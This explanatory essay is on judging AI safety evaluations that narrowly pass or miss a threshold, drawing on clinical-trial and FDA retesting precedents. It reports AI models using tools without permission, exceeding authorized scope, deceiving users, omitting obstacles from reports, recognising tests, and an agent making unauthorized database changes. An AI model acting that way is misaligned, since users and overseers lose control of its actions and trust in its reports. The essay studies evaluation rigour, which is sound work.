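Worst-result ratings also discard information. A model that barely reaches medium in one category gets the same overall rating as a model that is solidly medium in all four. A developer can avoid this by publishing the category ratings beside the overall one, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Adding categories also makes a mistakenly high overall rating more likely. If four categories were truly low and each had an independent 10% chance of being mistakenly rated medium, the overall rating would be too high about 34%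 of the time.

OpenAI has since changed the framework. Samadi describes a version that tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with high and critical thresholds for each. Persuasion is no longer a tracked category.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a launch depended on the verdict. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, in October. According to Cyprus Mail, the model was expected to be part of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and the company had a developer conference coming up. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed it had dropped the release.

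In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects. It fell short on staying within its scope and authorization, which means doing only what it has permission to do, and on how it told users about the work it had done. The model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up on a task when it runs into difficulty.

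Press reports describe some of the behaviour behind these judgements. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes a model that used external tools and services without asking for permission. Cyprus Mail cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose its actions.

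Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model that stops at every obstacle rarely exceeds its permission, while one that never gives up is more likely to look for a way around a restriction. Under a compensatory rule, OpenAI could have counted the improvement on laziness against the two shortfalls. It withheld the model, as either an all-must-pass rule or a hierarchy with scope and honesty as absolute criteria would require. The decision delayed a flagship product just before a conference, so it is better evidence than the GPT-4o rating that a developer will let shortfalls on some criteria outweigh gains on others.

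Outsiders cannot check the verdict, however, because OpenAI's statement gave no measure, threshold or score for staying within scope or for honest reporting, no figure for the improvement on laziness, and no rule for combining the results. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a near miss, but nobody outside the company can confirm that or know whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

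OpenAI probably had suitable measures for GPT-6.1 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3 for its predecessor, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deception of users. The tests include whether the model respects warnings, whether it leaves alone a honeypot (a tempting target planted by testers), and how it behaves when its search tool is broken. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. The company has not said whether it judged GPT-6.1 Astra by the same tests, or whether the pass threshold was a fixed number or the predecessor's score.

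OpenAI still released other models in the product line: GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on September 29, and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. According to Engadget, the company planned to keep Astra's base model, look for the root cause of the problems, and use further training that rewarded the correct behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after scrapping its predecessor. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had briefly paused training its most capable systems and recently resumed after cutting off the models' internet access.

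OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a similar score less reassuring. In thezvi's view, similar scores suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve.

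Omitting known obstacles is a failure of honest reporting, which was one of the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. Both models were therefore worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measure of honesty, but OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. It may have had a good reason. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's decline may have been smaller, or GPT-6 Astra may have been so far above the threshold that a slightly worse model could still meet it. But OpenAI may also have lowered the threshold, or accepted the decline because the model had improved in other ways. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need to know the threshold for honest reporting, both models' scores on it, and the rule OpenAI used to combine those scores with the other results.

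## Weighing a narrow miss against other evidence

A developer whose system narrowly misses one criterion nearly always has other results that look better. Drug trials often miss their primary endpoint while another result looks promising, so medical researchers have argued for decades about how much those other results should count. Later trials have shown who was right in several of these cases.

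The usual criterion in such trials is a P value below 0.05, so a trial with P = 0.06 narrowly misses it. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect.

### The strict position

On the strict view, a trial that misses its primary endpoint has failed, and its other findings only suggest hypotheses for a new trial. Freemantle (2001) defends this view in *Interpreting the results of secondary end points and subgroup analyses* for health policy decisions, such as which drugs a health service should provide. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* likewise describes primary endpoints as the basis for concluding that a study met its objectives.

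The main argument for strictness is that a trial with many outcomes has many chances of a lucky result (Section 5). The statistician Lemuel Moyé thinks of each trial as having a limited allowance of false positives. According to Sensible Medicine's *Can Data Just Speak for Itself?*, he argues that a primary endpoint with a P value above 0.05 uses up the whole allowance, so a striking result on another outcome is likely to be false.

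Trials of amlodipine for severe heart failure support him. The first trial clearly missed its primary endpoint, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for major cardiovascular events (P = 0.31). But among patients whose heart failure did not come from poor blood supply to the heart, deaths were 46% lower with amlodipine (95% interval 21% to 63%). The investigators had defined this subgroup in advance, and a test indicated that the drug's effect differed between these patients and the rest (P = 0.004). They concluded that the benefit was probably real. A second trial enrolled only such patients and found no benefit, and the two trials combined showed none either.

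Freemantle makes an exception for individual patients. Someone with a serious illness may have only one chance to benefit from a treatment, and a secondary result may be the best available estimate of its effect. A policy applies to all future patients and is hard to reverse, so it needs stronger evidence. Releasing an AI model is closer to setting a policy than to making one patient's choice.

### The totality position

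In *The Primary Outcome Is Positive*, Pocock and Stone (2016) object to reducing a trial's result to a yes or no. They want readers to consider all the evidence, including secondary outcomes, safety, and the trial's size and quality.

They propose twelve questions for a trial that misses its primary endpoint. Six are about whether the trial could have missed a real benefit: whether there was any sign of one, whether the trial was too small, whether it had the right outcome, patients and dose, and whether the investigators ran it properly. Four are about what else the same data might support, such as a claim of non-inferiority, a benefit in a subgroup, a good secondary outcome, or a different result under another method of analysis. The last two are about evidence from other trials and the biological case for the treatment.

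One of their examples is a trial of bisoprolol for heart failure with just over 600 patients. The hazard ratio for death was 0.80, but the confidence interval ran from 0.56 to 1.15 (P = 0.22). The trial was too small to be called negative, and its sponsors ran another with 2,647 patients. The second trial's hazard ratio was 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.81.

Another is ASCOT, which compared amlodipine with atenolol for high blood pressure. The primary endpoint, non-fatal heart attacks and deaths from coronary disease, had a hazard ratio of 0.90 (0.79 to 1.02, P = 0.11). The ratio was 0.77 (0.66 to 0.89) for strokes and 0.89 (0.81 to 0.99) for deaths from any cause. Strokes are a major danger of high blood pressure, so leaving them out of the primary endpoint was odd. Pocock and Stone think these results support the advice against using atenolol as an early choice.

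The totality position is strongest for results very close to the threshold, because the evidence does not change abruptly there. If the estimate's errors are normally distributed, a result with P = 0.05 is at most 6.8 times as likely under any true treatment effect as it would be with no effect. The maximum is 4.6 for P = 0.08 and over 200 for P = 0.001. Results at 0.05 and 0.08 are therefore both weak evidence, but a strict reader dismisses only the second.

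A reader commenting on Sensible Medicine's article challenges Moyé's idea of an allowance. The reader argues that if the police drop one suspect and arrest another, the earlier suspect doesn't weaken the fingerprint evidence against the second. This is right if the police had an independent reason to suspect the second person. But if they found him by checking thousands of people for a partial match, they could easily have the wrong man. People who search a failed trial for a good result are often in this latter position.

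Pocock and Stone are also less permissive than their list suggests. They find it hard to think of a subgroup benefit in a failed trial that a later trial confirmed. They also distrust biological arguments, because almost every drug that reaches a large trial has a good one. In their view, researchers should rarely claim success after a miss, and the usual choices are to run a better trial or give up. The two positions therefore lead to the same decision in most cases and differ mainly when other evidence is unusually strong.

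### How often a near miss moves further away

Researchers often describe a P value of 0.08 as a "trend towards significance", as if a few more patients would have brought it below 0.05. Wood, Freemantle and colleagues (2014), in *Trap of trends to statistical significance*, calculated how often extra data would do this, taking the trial's own estimate and its uncertainty as the only information about the true effect.

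The chance that the result becomes less significant is approximately

Φ(−z·(√(1 + f) − 1) / √f)

where z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, f is the amount of extra data as a fraction of the original amount, and Φ is the normal distribution function from Section 3. A P value of 0.08 corresponds to z = 1.75. If the investigators double the trial, f is 1, and the formula gives Φ(−0.725), or 23%. The same model gives the other figures:

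| Extra data | P = 0.08 moves further from 0.05 | P = 0.08 remains above 0.05 | P = 0.05 rises above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 65% | 38% |
| 20% | 35% | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | 23% | 30% | 21% |
| 1,000% | 10% | 11% | 8% |

So a trial at p = 0.08 is more likely than not to improve with more patients, but with 20% more it would still miss the criterion more than half the time. A trial that has just passed is in almost the same position. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* notes that its authors have never seen anyone describe 0.04 as trending away from significance, although this would be just as logical as describing 0.06 as trending towards it.

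Wood and colleagues also considered a second trial of the same size, analysed separately. If the first trial gave a p-value of exactly 0.05, the second has only a 50% chance of being significant. Even if the first gave a p-value of 0.001, about one repeat in six would not be significant.

These results come from a model, not from real trials. The model also uses no prior information about whether the treatment works, so in a field where most candidate drugs fail, results near the threshold will fall back more often than the table shows.

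### Carvedilol: fewer deaths but no better exercise

Carvedilol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart. *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality* (1996) reports on a US programme of four trials in 1,094 patients with heart failure. Investigators placed patients in a trial according to how well they could exercise, then randomly assigned 696 to carvedilol and 398 to placebo. Twenty-two patients died on carvedilol (3.2%), compared with 31 on placebo (7.8%). The estimated reduction in risk was 65%, with an interval from 39% to 80% (P < 0.001). The programme's safety board recommended stopping early.

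Three of the four carvedilol trials had exercise tolerance as their primary endpoint, and all three missed it. Deaths were neither a primary nor a secondary endpoint. In May 1996, an FDA advisory panel voted 4 to 2 against approving the drug for heart failure. The Pharma Letter's *SB Fails To Get CHF Backing For Carvedilol* (1996) reports the advisers' observation that nothing confirmed the one US trial in which the drug had slowed the disease. During the licensing process, Milton Packer, who represented the sponsor, argued that the results came out the same way however one combined the endpoints afterwards. An adviser replied that the primary endpoints were an exception, and Packer conceded that they "don't make it, no matter how creative you are".

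The panel considered the drug again in February 1997 and voted 8 to 2 in favour, according to BioCentury's *Cardiovascular panel relents* (1997). By then there was a new trial of 415 patients from Australia and New Zealand. *More News on Carvedilol* suggests that this trial and a reanalysis of the US data influenced the vote. The panel had also changed from one with many statisticians to one with more clinicians.

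Moyé and another statistician, Lloyd Fisher, published opposing papers on the case in 1999. Fisher defended the approval, arguing that the evidence on deaths was too strong to set aside because of a missed exercise endpoint. Moyé replied that choosing an endpoint in advance gives no protection if investigators can replace it whenever another result is impressive, and that the public would then receive some drugs that do not work.

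A later trial in patients with severe heart failure confirmed that carvedilol saves lives. *Effect of carvedilol on survival in severe chronic heart failure* reports 190 deaths on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a 35% reduction in the risk of death (19% to 48%). The earlier estimate of 65% was probably too high, because it came from only 53 deaths in a programme that stopped early, and a trial is more likely to stop early when chance has made the benefit look large. The later patients were also sicker, which may explain some of the difference.

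Carvedilol's success does not prove that the second panel judged correctly. Freemantle thinks the decision may not have served the public, given what anyone could know at the time. Sensible Medicine also cites vesnarinone, another heart-failure drug, whose first trial found a large reduction in deaths, an unplanned finding that a larger trial did not confirm. In 1997, an adviser could not tell from the P value whether carvedilol would turn out like vesnarinone. But carvedilol's benefit was real, so waiting for another large trial would have led to more deaths.

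The FDA faced a similar choice over CAPRICORN, a trial of carvedilol in 1,959 patients who had survived a heart attack. During the trial, the investigators changed the primary endpoint from deaths to deaths or hospital admissions for any reason. The result on the new endpoint was not statistically significant (P = 0.30). Deaths fell from 15% to 12% (P = 0.03), which would have met the usual 5% level under the original plan. Pink Sheet's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim* reports that the result for deaths needed a P value of 0.004 under the new plan. The FDA still approved the drug for these patients. Its advisers could draw on other carvedilol trials and long experience with other beta-blockers, more evidence than the first carvedilol panel had.

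### Pioglitazone and a claim based on a secondary endpoint

The PROactive trial compared pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, with placebo in 5,238 patients over about three years. Its primary endpoint included deaths, heart attacks, strokes, acute coronary syndrome, procedures on blood vessels and leg amputations. Such events occurred in 514 patients on pioglitazone and 572 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.90, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.02.

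The main secondary endpoint, which included only deaths, heart attacks and strokes, had 301 events on pioglitazone and 358 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98, P = 0.027). The published conclusions emphasised this result and played down the miss, a practice called spin (Section 10).

Subtracting one set of counts from the other leaves 213 patients on pioglitazone and 214 on placebo who had one of the additional events but no death, heart attack or stroke. The drug had no visible effect on the size of this group, so including it diluted the difference in the rest. Pocock and Stone accept this explanation and describe the additional events as random noise.

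But the investigators had expected those events to be informative when they chose the endpoint. If the drug had prevented amputations but not deaths, they could just as easily have argued that the broad endpoint was the right one. Pocock, McMurray and Collier (2015) conclude in *Statistical Controversies in Reporting of Clinical Trials* that such a result usually deserves a more cautious reading than it received in the publication.

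A later trial, IRIS, gave the claim some indirect support. It found fewer strokes and heart attacks among patients taking pioglitazone, but its patients had insulin resistance and a recent stroke, not diabetes. PROactive's secondary result was therefore a good reason for further research but could not establish the benefit by itself.

### Aducanumab and the advisers' vote

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, ran two trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with the same design and more than 1,600 patients each. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both because an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed.

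Biogen then analysed a larger set of data that it had collected before stopping the trials. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo in EMERGE (P = 0.01), but 2% more in ENGAGE. Biogen argued that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. That may be correct, but Biogen reached this explanation by looking for differences between the trials after their results had disagreed.

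In November 2020, ten of eleven FDA advisers voted that EMERGE could not serve as the primary evidence that aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. The agency used a procedure called accelerated approval, on the grounds that removing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients.

The other evidence here was weaker than the drop in deaths in the carvedilol case. Deaths matter more to patients than exercise tolerance, but a drop in plaques matters only if it slows the disease, and the two trials had not settled whether it does. Biogen had to run another trial to confirm the benefit, but in January 2024 it gave up the drug and ended that trial, so nobody knows whether EMERGE or ENGAGE was closer to the drug's true effect.

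### Narrow passes that later failed

The SAINT I trial tested NXY-059, a drug meant to protect the brain after a stroke. It met its primary endpoint for disability (P = 0.038) but showed no benefit on two important secondary measures, neurological damage and daily functioning. Pocock and Stone consider this weak evidence. The larger SAINT II trial found no significant effect (P = 0.33), and its investigators concluded that the drug was ineffective.

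AMX0035, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, followed the same course after approval. In a trial of 137 patients called CENTAUR, those on the drug lost physical function more slowly over 24 weeks (P = 0.03). FDA advisers voted 6 to 4 against the drug in March 2022 and 7 to 2 in favour that September, and the FDA approved it the same month. A larger trial, PHOENIX, followed 664 patients for 48 weeks and missed its primary endpoint by a wide margin (P = 0.67). The manufacturer, Amylyx, withdrew the drug in 2024.

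In Wood and colleagues' model, a trial with nearly five times as many patients as CENTAUR would have had almost a 90% chance of success. One failure cannot refute that figure, but the model does not include how many earlier ALS drugs had failed, which an adviser in 2022 could consider.

If CENTAUR had ended with P = 0.06, people would have asked whether the trial was too small and whether other studies agreed with it. They had just as much reason to ask at the actual result, P = 0.03. Pocock and Stone recommend asking such questions about trials that pass, and note that proof beyond reasonable doubt needs a P value closer to 0.001.

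The invented company should likewise recheck its narrow pass on injected instructions as carefully as its near miss on harmful requests.

### What made the other evidence count

Independent evidence had the best record. CAPRICORN's result for deaths was weak on its own, but it agreed with trials of the same drug in other patients and of similar drugs in the same kind of patient. Other results from the trial that missed are less useful, because a single chance difference can affect several outcomes at once. If one group happens to be healthier at the start, it may have fewer deaths, strokes and hospital stays.

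Presetting an analysis is necessary for a strong claim but not sufficient. The amlodipine subgroup was preset, and its result still misled the investigators. Analyses chosen after the results are known are even weaker evidence. TOPCAT, a trial of spironolactone for heart failure, narrowly missed its threshold, with a hazard ratio of 0.89 (0.77 to 1.04). When analysts left out Russia and Georgia, where very few patients had reached the endpoint, the ratio became 0.82 (0.69 to 0.98). There may have been a real problem in those two countries, but the second figure would be much more convincing if the TOPCAT investigators had set a rule for excluding such sites in advance.

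A large trial helps because its estimate is more precise and less likely to be exaggerated. In the two carvedilol results, for example, the estimate based on 53 deaths was almost twice the one based on 320.

A more serious outcome can justify giving a finding more attention, because patients care more about survival than about their ability to exercise. But it does not make the finding more likely to be true. The findings for amlodipine and vesnarinone that turned out to be false also concerned deaths. Advisers impressed by the importance of an outcome can easily overlook how few events the finding is based on.

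### When the miss concerns harm

In most of these trials, the estimate favoured the drug, but it was uncertain whether the benefit was real. PROactive, for example, estimated a 10% reduction in events. The invented assistant's 2.3% is above its 2% limit, so the company's best estimate is that the assistant fails. The assistant in Section 2 that gave 17 harmful answers is more like PROactive, because it missed only the stricter criterion, when its interval extended past 2%. The totality argument therefore supports that assistant more strongly than the one at 2.3%.

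Other evidence must also concern the same harm. The patients who lived longer on carvedilol were the same people who had hoped to exercise more, so they could weigh one benefit against the other. An AI developer usually cannot make such a trade for the people a model harms (Section 5).

Results on a graver harm are relevant, but a small test provides little evidence. If the assistant answered none of 100 grave requests, the true rate at which it answers such requests could still be almost 3%.

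Suppose, however, that an outside team had planned its own test of the same assistant before anyone saw the company's count. Using its own prompts and graders, the team tested 10,000 harmful requests and found 150 harmful answers, a rate of 1.5% with an interval from about 1.3% to 1.8%. Because this test was planned in advance, independent, large and about the right harm, it would be a good reason to think the true rate is below 2%. The company would still have missed its criterion, and would need a rule or a waiver that allowed it to use the outside result.

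Another difference is that a patient with ALS can consent to trying an unproven drug and bears most of the risk, while the outsiders whom an unsafe assistant could harm have not consented (Section 1).

Unplanned findings deserve more weight when they point to harm. Pocock and colleagues observe that regulators already treat them this way, and would pay little attention to an equally strong sign of benefit. They think regulators can give signs of harm too much weight, and cite the excess of heart-failure admissions on saxagliptin in SAVOR (Section 4), a hazard ratio of 1.27. Heart failure was one of ten secondary endpoints, and trials of two related drugs found ratios of 1.07 and 1.00. When they combined the three trials, the ratio was 1.13 or 1.12 depending on the method, and only one of the two intervals excluded no effect. A regulator that banned saxagliptin on this evidence might deprive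 patients of a drug they need.

A company can respond to such a finding more easily before it releases its assistant. If staff notice an unexpected cluster of harmful answers in a test the assistant passed, they can retest that kind of request before launch. They can also investigate an unexpected cluster of good answers in a test it failed, but the release should wait until they have done so.

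## Testing again after a near miss

The invented assistant gave 23 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and the limit was 20. Someone at the company will suggest testing again, which may be reasonable because the plan in Section 2 allows one larger test after a near miss. But "testing again" can mean three things. The company can repeat the test on the same assistant and replace the old result with the new one, which gives the assistant another chance to pass by luck. It can add requests and count all the answers together, which gives a better estimate of the same rate. Or it can repair the assistant and test the new version, which is a new system whose rate of harmful answers nobody knows yet.

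### How often a rerun passes

Suppose the assistant's true rate of harmful answers is 2.3%, which doesn't meet the criterion. In a fresh run with 1,000 requests, it will give 20 or fewer harmful answers, and so pass, about 31% of the time. If the company makes up to k fresh runs and stops at the first pass, the chance of a pass is 1 − (1 − 0.31)ᵏ. That is 52% for two runs, 67% for three and 84% for five. A company that took the best of three runs would release this assistant about two times in three, and could truthfully report that it had passed the test.

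Reruns raise the chance of passing most when the system is close to the limit. At a true rate of 3%, the best of three runs passes only about 10% of the time. A rerun is therefore most likely to give the wrong verdict after a near miss, which is also when it is most tempting.

The table compares five things the company could do after the first 23 harmful answers. In each case the assistant passes if its measured rate is at most 2%.

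| Next step | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2.3% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| One fresh run of 1,000, first run dropped | 31% | 73% |
| Best of three fresh runs of 1,000, first run dropped | 67% | 98% |
| 1,000 more requests, counted with the first 1,000 | 12% | 47% |
| 5,000 fresh requests, judged alone | 8% | 87% |
| 5,000 more requests, counted with the first 1,000 | 5% | 79% |

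Dropping the first run and taking the best of three lets nearly every good assistant pass, but also most bad ones. Adding only 1,000 requests to the count makes it hard for a good assistant to pass, because it must give at most 17 harmful answers in the second run to make up for the 23 in the first. The larger tests distinguish better between good and bad assistants.

A rerun can hide a problem even more easily when the only evidence is one bad run. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) let AI agents work in simulated business software and compared the database before and after each run to find changes the agents should not have made. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 did such damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single rerun would show no damage about 84% of the time, and an auditor would need roughly 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

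Reruns can also happen without anyone deciding to rerun a test. Khurdi found that the test software he had adopted restarted a run after any error, with a new random seed, and kept only the last attempt. He limited the software to one attempt per run.

### Investigating before retesting

Drug manufacturers have had to settle when a laboratory may test again, because every batch must meet its specifications before sale. The rules are in the FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a non-binding guidance document that also explains the binding regulations. When a result falls outside the limits, the laboratory should proceed in this order:

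1. The analyst and a supervisor check the procedure, the raw data, the calculations and the instruments, if possible before anyone throws away the test solutions.
2. If they find and document an error that could have caused the result, they invalidate it, and a retest replaces it. They keep the original data.
3. If they find no such error, the manufacturer's quality unit investigates how the batch was made. The investigation may include retests of the original sample, up to a maximum number that a written procedure fixed in advance.
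4. When the retests end, the quality unit judges the batch on all the results, passing and failing. If they are unsatisfactory, it must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

The number of retests must not depend on their results. FDA inspectors found firms that kept testing until they got a pass, then ignored the earlier failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance".

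Averaging can hide a failure too. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the labelled amount of its active ingredient. If the first result is 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%, the average is 90%, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but their spread suggests that the measurements are unreliable. The FDA wants the quality unit to look at the individual results in both cases.

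The guidance does allow a manufacturer to release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5% and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, the production records show nothing unusual, and the batch's other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the 89.5% did not reflect the true quality of the batch.

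The invented company could not use this argument for its 23 harmful answers. The drug assay is so precise that 89.5% and 99% can hardly both be right, but counts of 23 and 19 can easily come from the same assistant. A second run with 19 would therefore not suggest that the first had gone wrong. If seven more runs had each found 12 harmful answers, the 23 would look odd, but the company would not need to discard it, because the total would be 107 in 8,000, or 1.3%, and the assistant would still pass.

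Before it tests again, the company should read the transcripts and check the graders, the test software and the version of the assistant under test. If it finds that a server fault removed the assistant's safety instructions for 200 of the requests, it can invalidate all 200 answers, including the harmless ones, and replace them with answers to 200 new requests. If it suspects grading errors, it should have the graders grade all 1,000 answers again without knowing the earlier grades, because reviewing only the 23 answers graded harmful could lower the count of harmful answers but not raise it.

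The FDA also wants caution when a result is low but within the limits, so these checks should cover narrow passes too (Section 6).

Once a manufacturer has rejected a batch, the FDA sets no limit on further tests to find the cause. An AI company can likewise run as many experiments as it wants on an assistant that failed its evaluation, as long as none of them counts toward a pass.

### The Barr Laboratories case

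Much of this approach comes from a dispute over how strict the rules should be. In 1992 the US government sued Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, over its manufacturing and testing. In February 1993 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected important parts of both sides' arguments in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*.

The government argued that a firm must reject a batch after a single failing result unless it can invalidate that result. Its expert accepted that this would apply even to one bad tablet in a million. The judge, Alfred Wolin, called this position extreme. Investigators cannot always identify a laboratory mistake, and he thought firms should have some room for scientific judgement.

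Barr had a fixed procedure for chemical tests. If its investigation of a failing result was inconclusive, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both of their results passed, Barr averaged all three and released the batch if the average also passed. With a lower limit of 90, results of 89, 91 and 91 would have been enough. Judge Wolin rejected the procedure, although he acknowledged that other firms used it. The right number of retests depends on the history of the product and the batch, and a firm has to do enough of them to show that the failure was an anomaly. An FDA inspector testified that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough, but that seven out of eight might be. (The FDA's later example, with one failure and seven passes, has exactly this ratio.)

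Barr's procedure was much stricter than taking the best of several runs. If the invented company followed it after a first run with 23 harmful answers, both new runs would have to pass, and the three runs together could contain at most 60 harmful answers. An assistant with a true rate of 2.3% would meet both conditions only about 7% of the time.

The court also distinguished retesting a sample from taking a new one. A firm may take a new sample if it has evidence, not just a suspicion, that the first was unrepresentative. An AI company that blames its miss on an unlucky set of requests should meet the same standard. It could show, for instance, that a software error had drawn half the requests from one category.

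The ruling required Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had validated how it made them, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*. An article in the trade magazine BioPharm International criticizes "peculiar judicial conclusions" that helped to turn a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But it also describes repeated testing until a sample passes as the most significant abuse of statistics in the field, which supports the court's main prohibition.

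### Adding data by a preset rule

The FDA's warning about averages does not rule out counting several runs together, because the agency accepts an average when the written test method defines it in advance as a single result. Counting all the runs together is also the natural method for a rate, since each additional request improves the estimate. Requiring every run to pass would be too strict, because an assistant with a true rate of 1.8% would pass all eight runs of 1,000 requests only about 8% of the time.

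The company should still publish the count from each run. If two runs of the same size found 23 and 5 harmful answers, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance, and the company should find out what had changed before combining the results.

Combining runs still leaves some bias, because a company that adds data only after a miss can reverse an unlucky miss but never a lucky pass. Before any testing, an assistant with a true rate of 2.3% has a 31% chance of passing a single run. That chance rises to 36% if the company will add 1,000 requests to the count after a miss, and to 52% if it will replace the first run with a new one.

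A sequential design allows for this by treating every look at the data as a chance to make a mistake. Take the strict criterion from Section 2, under which an assistant at exactly 2% may have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the company applied that standard after every 1,000 requests, up to 5,000, and stopped at the first pass, the real risk would be about 13%. It can avoid this by planning two looks and dividing the 5% between them:

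- After 1,000 requests, the assistant passes if it has given at most 11 harmful answers. At a true rate of 2%, the chance of this is about 2%.
- Otherwise the test continues to 5,000 requests, and the assistant passes if it has given at most 80 in total. At a true rate of 2%, the chance of this is also about 2%.

The chance of passing at either look is at most the sum of the chances at each, so it stays below 5%. An assistant with a true harmful-answer rate of 1% would finish after the first 1,000 requests about 70% of the time. The drawback is a stricter limit at the end. A single test with 5,000 requests could have allowed 83 harmful answers, and an assistant with a true rate of 1.5% would have passed it about 84% of the time, compared with 76% under the two-look plan.

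The company has to write such a plan before the first look. If it has already seen the 23 and has no plan, its best choice is to record the miss, set the size and limit of one larger test in advance, and accept the result. Khurdi avoided the problem by committing to 32 runs of his most important task for the larger models before he had any results from them. He thought that collecting more data only when an interval looked too wide was biased.

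### Two teams that kept an unwelcome verdict

More data helps only if chance is the problem. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use one language model to judge, from part of another model's reasoning, whether that model's answer would be correct. They first had to show that the judge gave consistent readings. In one test, the judge ranked ten candidates for each of 100 requests, and the researchers sent the same 100 requests again a day later. Their preset criterion was an identical ranking at least 99% of the time, but the rankings were identical only 78% of the time.

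This result would have looked much better on easier measures. The judge chose the same top candidate 95% of the time and put pairs of candidates in the same order 98.6% of the time. Both figures are below 99%, but using the second would have turned a clear miss into a near miss. Zhu and Zhang reported both and kept the failing verdict. They also counted all 22 changed rankings and did not keep replaying requests to get a match.

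An earlier version of the judge had to rank four candidates consistently when asked twice. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the required 0.90. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version that averaged many samples, with up to 748,000 calls to the model, and it failed in all 500 simulations. The candidates' scores were almost tied, and in about a third of the groups some were exactly tied, so more samples could not establish an order.

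The researchers admit that they set both thresholds without first measuring how consistent such a judge could be. A pilot study with about 2% of the calls would have shown that neither was reachable. Keeping the verdict was honest, but failing a criterion that no judge of this kind can meet is weak evidence about the one under test. In their simulation, a judge that combined nine rankings into one agreed with itself 99.9% of the time. They could have defined the measure that way at the start, but they did not use the simulation to change the verdict.

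Their result also matters to companies that use language models as graders. If the invented company's grader is inconsistent, grading the same 1,000 answers again could change the count from 23 to 20 by chance. The company should decide beforehand how many times the model will grade each answer and how to combine the grades.

Khurdi wanted to estimate how often a single run misses damage that an agent sometimes does. His plan required at least eight model-task pairs in which damage had occurred, but the three models he had reserved for the final test produced only five. He could have reached eight by adding a few weaker models, which do damage on more tasks. He declined because that would have met the number but defeated its purpose, and he reported the estimate as underpowered.

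The plan required a miss rate above 0.5. Khurdi got 0.575 when he weighted each pair equally and 0.494 when he weighted pairs by how often damage occurred, and the plan's wording allowed either method. He used the higher figure as his main result but disclosed that the lower one failed the criterion.

He did not fully follow his plan, which called for repeating two sets of runs with the reserved models because more than 20% of the runs in each had ended in errors. He kept them, noting that the estimate would have risen to 0.625 without them. This choice worked against his own claim, so it was probably not self-serving, but it shows that even a careful researcher can break a retest rule. Both papers are preprints about measurement methods, and neither team had a product that depended on the result.

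### Testing a repaired system

If the company repairs the assistant, the old results, including the passes, no longer count for or against the new version. The new version needs a new test, with requests the engineers have not used.

Suppose the engineers train the assistant to refuse the 23 requests it answered, and the training has no effect on any others. The assistant would then give no harmful answers on the old 1,000 requests but still give about 23 on 1,000 new ones. Real repairs usually generalise better than this, but a test that reuses the old requests cannot measure how much better. The company should therefore keep one set of requests for development and another that the engineers never see. Khurdi had a similar rule for models. If he fixed his test software after running a reserved model, that model no longer counted as reserved and he had to start again with a fresh one.

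New requests don't protect the company if it keeps testing repaired versions until one passes. Under the strict criterion, each version at exactly 2% has up to a 5% chance of passing, so with five such versions the chance that at least one passes is up to 23%. The company can limit the number of attempts or demand stronger evidence at each one. Judge Wolin accepted occasional remixing, in which a manufacturer blends a faulty batch again, but he thought a firm that often had to remix probably had a faulty process, which cast doubt even on the batches that had passed. Similarly, an AI company that has to patch every release after its final test should suspect a problem in its training.

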